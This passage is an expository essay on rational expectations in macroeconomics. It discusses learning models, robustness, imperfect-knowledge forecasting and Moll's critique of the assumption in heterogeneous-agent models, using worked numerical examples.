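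This works for people who repeat an action often and soon see the result. Sargent thought theories of this kind are most likely to apply in recurrent situations. He contrasted these with Eastern Europe after 1989, where people faced new and unclear rules. A mill that buys wheat every week resembles the billiards player, but a household that takes out two mortgages in a lifetime does not. Even repetition may not be enough, since Adam and colleagues found that professional forecasters, who predict the same variables every quarter, put too much trust in their private information.

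Simon Wren-Lewis offers a more practical defense in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Utility and Disutility of Rational Expectations*. Macroeconomists usually want to study something other than expectations, and he says they can feasibly assume only that people are very naive or that they have rational expectations. That is a good reason to assume rational expectations when doing so hardly affects the answer. But in Lucas's example the answer depends almost entirely on that assumption, and economists now have alternatives that are neither naive nor fully rational.

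Another defense, which Muth relied on, is that individual errors cancel out across a market. If the errors of 100 forecasters are independent, the error in their average forecast is typically a tenth of one person's. But if any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average's typical error stays above half of one person's, however many people take part. Economists who learned from the same textbooks probably make correlated errors. Professional forecasters' average forecast of US interest rates was typically too high for almost four decades, so their errors did not cancel.

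Disagreement can matter even when errors cancel out. Suppose firms will build a new factory only if they expect demand to grow by more than 6%. If they all expect 5%, none builds. If half expect no growth and half expect 10%, the average is still 5%, but half build.

A third defense is that markets weed out people with inaccurate beliefs. Muth assumed that good forecasting has survival value. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, answered that competition will drive out producers who forecast badly only if good forecasting is worth its cost. A farm that spends $50,000 on forecasts to earn an extra $20,000 will fail sooner than a similar farm that forecasts carelessly.

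Lawrence Blume and David Easley stated the conditions for survival precisely in 2006. In an economy where people can bet on every possible event and nothing blocks a mutually beneficial trade, wealth eventually ends up with those whose beliefs are closest to the truth, provided that everyone is equally patient. The process is easiest to see for traders who value each doubling of their spending equally:

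A's wealth ÷ B's wealth = starting ratio × (probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to it)

Suppose recessions happen in 20% of years. Tara thinks the chance is 20% each year and Umar thinks it is 30%. Each recession reduces Tara's wealth relative to Umar's by a third, and each good year raises it by a seventh. These changes follow the odds form of Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of belief. In a typical decade, with two recessions, her relative wealth grows by 29%. If they start with equal wealth, at that rate she will need almost 180 years to own 99% of their combined wealth.

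Markets can take centuries to remove an error of ten percentage points, even when people can bet on everything. Real households can't bet on most of what matters to them, and the proof doesn't cover economies without those markets. A worker who is wrong about inflation still earns a wage and still affects prices by spending it. An economics professor who is wrong about the multiplier keeps her salary, so there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate her opinion.

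### Learning the model from experience

Sargent began to study learning in order to strengthen the case for rational expectations. Critics said the theory assumed people knew too much, so he and others asked whether people who started with wrong beliefs would find the right ones by behaving like econometricians.

QuantEcon works through a market first studied by Margaret Bray, with this equation for the price:

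price = 5 + 0.7 × expected price + a random shock

People expect the price to be the average of past prices, counting their starting belief as 50 earlier observations. If they all expect 10, the price averages 12, so they gradually raise their expectations until they reach 16.67. When everyone expects 16.67, the price averages 16.67, so they have reached rational expectations without knowing the equation.

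Learning of this kind succeeds in the market if the number multiplying the expected price is less than 1. In Muth's farm market that number is −γ/β, which is always negative, so farmers who averaged past prices would also reach the rational expectation. If the number were 1.2, every rise in expectations would raise the average price by even more, and beliefs would move away from the equilibrium. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed this idea into a general test, *expectational stability*, which shows whether people who start near an equilibrium will reach it by learning.

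Even successful learning can be slow. In QuantEcon's simulation of Bray's market, people who began with the wrong belief had moved only about halfway to the correct one after 400 periods, or 100 years if each period is a quarter.

Disagreement shrinks much faster than error in this market. Suppose half the people initially expect a price of 2 and the other half expect 10. After 400 periods, their initial beliefs have a weight of only 11%, so their expectations differ by about 0.9 instead of 8. Yet the average expectation is about 11, still more than 5 below the equilibrium. People's expectations converge quickly because everyone averages the same prices, but they approach the equilibrium slowly because low expectations keep those prices down. Forecasters who agree may therefore still be far from rational expectations.

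For disagreement to last, people have to learn in different ways. People who suspect the economy keeps changing should give recent data more weight, and they may differ on how much more. Suppose inflation has been 2% for many years and then stays at 6% for four. Someone who moves her expectation a fifth of the way towards each new figure will expect 4.4%, while someone who moves a twentieth of the way will expect 2.7%. In 2016, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found a similar difference in household surveys. People's expectations depended on the inflation they had lived through, and new figures moved the young more than the old. New generations can therefore keep the disagreement going.

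Learning models also have drawbacks. The modeler has to choose which variables people in the model watch and what kind of equation they fit, and Sargent worried that the results depend on these choices. Each choice also adds a parameter that economists must estimate, and Lucas warned them to "beware of theorists bearing free parameters." Board (1994) limited people's computing power in *Polynomially Bounded Rationality* and concluded that they are unlikely to be able to learn even some fairly simple economies.

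Learning rates can be hard to estimate from data. QuantEcon simulated Bray's market with people who moved their expectations 5% of the way towards each new price, then tested whether an econometrician could distinguish this rate from 8%. None of 20 simulated samples ruled out 8% with 500 periods of data, while 60% did with 5,000 periods. Since 500 quarters is 125 years, economists who drop the shared model may go on disagreeing about how people learn.

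### Sharing a model but not trusting it

Sargent and Lars Hansen took a different approach in their work on *robustness*, in which everyone still shares one model but fears that it is wrong. People consider similar models that would be hard to tell apart from their own, and choose actions that would turn out tolerably well under the worst of them. They ignore models that differ more, because the data would already have ruled those out.

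In a common version of the theory, a person acts as if a bad outcome had these odds:

worst-case odds = the model's odds × e^(loss ÷ θ)

The loss is how much worse off the bad outcome would leave that person, and θ measures how much they trust the model. If θ is very large, they act on the model's odds. Suppose the shared model gives a recession a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and θ is such that each unit of loss doubles the odds. A builder who would lose 2 units in a recession acts as if the odds were even, or 50%. A civil servant who would lose 1 unit acts as if they were 1 to 2, or 33%.

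An observer who saw only their choices would think they had different beliefs, and Sargent called this a disciplined way to model differences in belief. Yet both would say 20% if asked what their model implies. The theory fits two central bankers who agree on the forecast when one wants more insurance against its being wrong, but it does not fit Elena and Diego, who start from different models. Christopher Sims objected to the theory for another reason, arguing that it is better to represent such fears within ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

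### Leaving some of the forecast open

Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg, whom Kay cites, depart further from the shared model. They argue that nobody can specify in advance how people's understanding of the economy will develop, because people keep learning things that were not in anyone's model. They still want to keep part of Muth's approach, and *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance* credits him with the insight that people relate their forecasts to how they think the economy works.

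In the *imperfect knowledge* approach, people may forecast with different models, and the economist restricts only how people revise their models. In an invented example, Vera values a share at 10 times the company's yearly earnings, and Walt values it at 20 times. Earnings then rise from $5 to $6 a share. If neither changes their multiple, Vera's valuation rises from $50 to $60 and Walt's from $100 to $120. If Vera cuts her multiple to 9, her valuation still rises, to $54, but if she cuts it to 8, her valuation falls to $48.

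Both valuations will move in the same direction as earnings as long as neither person cuts their multiple by more than a sixth. An economist who assumes that revisions are usually moderate can therefore predict that the share price will tend to follow earnings. She doesn't need to know who is right, but she doesn't predict when somebody will make a large revision and reverse the price.

This approach treats disagreement as a normal feature of a market, which a standard rational-expectations model cannot do. But it predicts directions, not amounts, and it offers little guidance on how revisions would change under a new policy. An economist could not use it to determine whether an investment credit would save firms $2.90 or $11.40 a machine. Economists have been reluctant to accept that loss. Sargent, borrowing a phrase from Sims, called the alternatives to rational expectations a "wilderness"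 because a researcher who drops the shared model has to choose among so many replacements.

### When the shared model is too complicated to use

In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024), Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics argues that assuming a shared model no longer even simplifies the economist's work in one important class of models, those in which households differ in income and wealth. Macroeconomists adopted these models partly because they can check them against data on individual households.

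In older models with one typical household, the interest rate depends on the total amount of capital and on productivity. Once households differ, it depends on who owns what:

interest rate = r*(the whole distribution of income and wealth, productivity)

The distribution of wealth matters because the rich and the poor save at different rates. Suppose people with more than $60,000 save 6% of their wealth each year and everyone else saves 2%. Two people with $50,000 each save $2,000 between them. If one of them has all $100,000, they save $6,000. Total wealth is the same in both cases, but next year's capital differs, so next year's interest rate will too.

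To decide on a mortgage, a household with rational expectations forecasts interest rates by forecasting the wealth of everyone in the economy, which requires knowing how everyone else saves. Describing the distribution of wealth on a computer may take 100,000 numbers. Mathematicians nicknamed the resulting problem the "Monster equation". Moll asks how anyone can assume that households solve it when economists' best computers struggle to.

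Friedman would reply that households need only act as if they had solved the forecasting problem. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith gave this some support in 1998 with a model in which people who forecast prices from average wealth alone did almost as well as if they had used the whole wealth distribution. Moll doubts that people do even this, since he knows of no evidence that anyone predicts interest rates from average wealth.

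Giving people different information does not solve the problem. Moll points out that theories of noisy information and rational inattention drop only the assumption of full information. People in these theories must still know how the economy would behave under rational expectations to make the best use of their partial information. A household that observes the wealth distribution imperfectly has a harder calculation to do than one that observes it clearly.

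Moll would instead have people forecast prices directly, perhaps from current prices and a few other facts. Their forecasts could differ. Given those forecasts, the economist finds the prices at which markets clear today, an outcome called a *temporary equilibrium*. The challenge is to decide which forecasts to allow. Moll wants them to be easy to compute, to match survey evidence, and to respond when policy changes. The last condition addresses Lucas's critique, because a household that always predicted interest rates from their past average would be slow to adjust to a new Federal Reserve policy. Moll discusses several candidates, including learning, but does not choose one and admits in a footnote to not knowing the solution.

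His argument doesn't depend on disagreement, because households would be unable to solve the equations even if economists all accepted the same ones. But the argument undermines the idea that people disagree only because they have seen different things, since it removes the reason to think they would all interpret the same things in the same way.

### Which assumptions the disagreement counts against

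A standard rational-expectations model combines several assumptions, and economists' disagreement is evidence against some of them and not others.

| Assumption | What it requires | What economists' disagreement implies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing | Each person makes the best choice given their own beliefs | Nothing, since people with different beliefs can all do this |
| Full information | Everyone has the same complete information | It is false for forecasters with private sources, but this doesn't explain disputes over published studies |
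| Common prior | Everyone starts with the same probabilities, including for rival models | It is probably false, unless poor reasoning explains the disputes |
| Shared known model | Everyone is certain of the same, correct model | It is false for economists |

The assumptions of a shared known model and a common prior are easy to confuse. Two economists could both start by giving a Keynesian model a 60% chance of being right and a monetarist one 40%. They would have a common prior, but neither would know which model was correct. If they saw the same evidence, they would still agree on the probabilities. Uncertainty about the model is therefore enough to contradict the assumption of a shared known model, but only disagreement casts doubt on the common prior.

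The economist Charles Manski, whom Moll quotes, gives a reason to think that households and firms lack a shared model, though disagreement among economists doesn't show this directly. Anyone who wants to learn the true probabilities faces the same difficulties as an empirical economist, such as small samples and rival explanations that fit the data equally well. If economists who spend their careers studying the multiplier can't agree on its size, households, which spend far less time on the question, are unlikely to have worked it out.

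But a household may not need to know the multiplier. Sargent noted that a small firm or household has to predict only what actually happens, such as next year's prices. A government also has to predict what would happen under policies it hasn't chosen, and much of what economists argue about is the effect of such policies. A baker can have a good idea of next month's flour price while economists argue about how that price would change if the government bought up half the harvest.

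Economists are also unusual people to generalize from. They may win attention by holding a distinctive view, and they lose little by being wrong about minimum wages. A restaurant owner who misjudges how customers will respond to higher prices loses money within weeks, so she has more reason and more opportunity to correct the mistake. But she may never think about questions that don't affect her restaurant, and her beliefs about national inflation could be much worse than an economist's.

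Economists' disagreement is strong evidence against a model in which households work out prices from a correct theory of the whole economy, but weak evidence against a model in which households only predict prices well. To find out whether an investment credit will change what firms buy, researchers would have to ask the firms how long they expect the credit to last.
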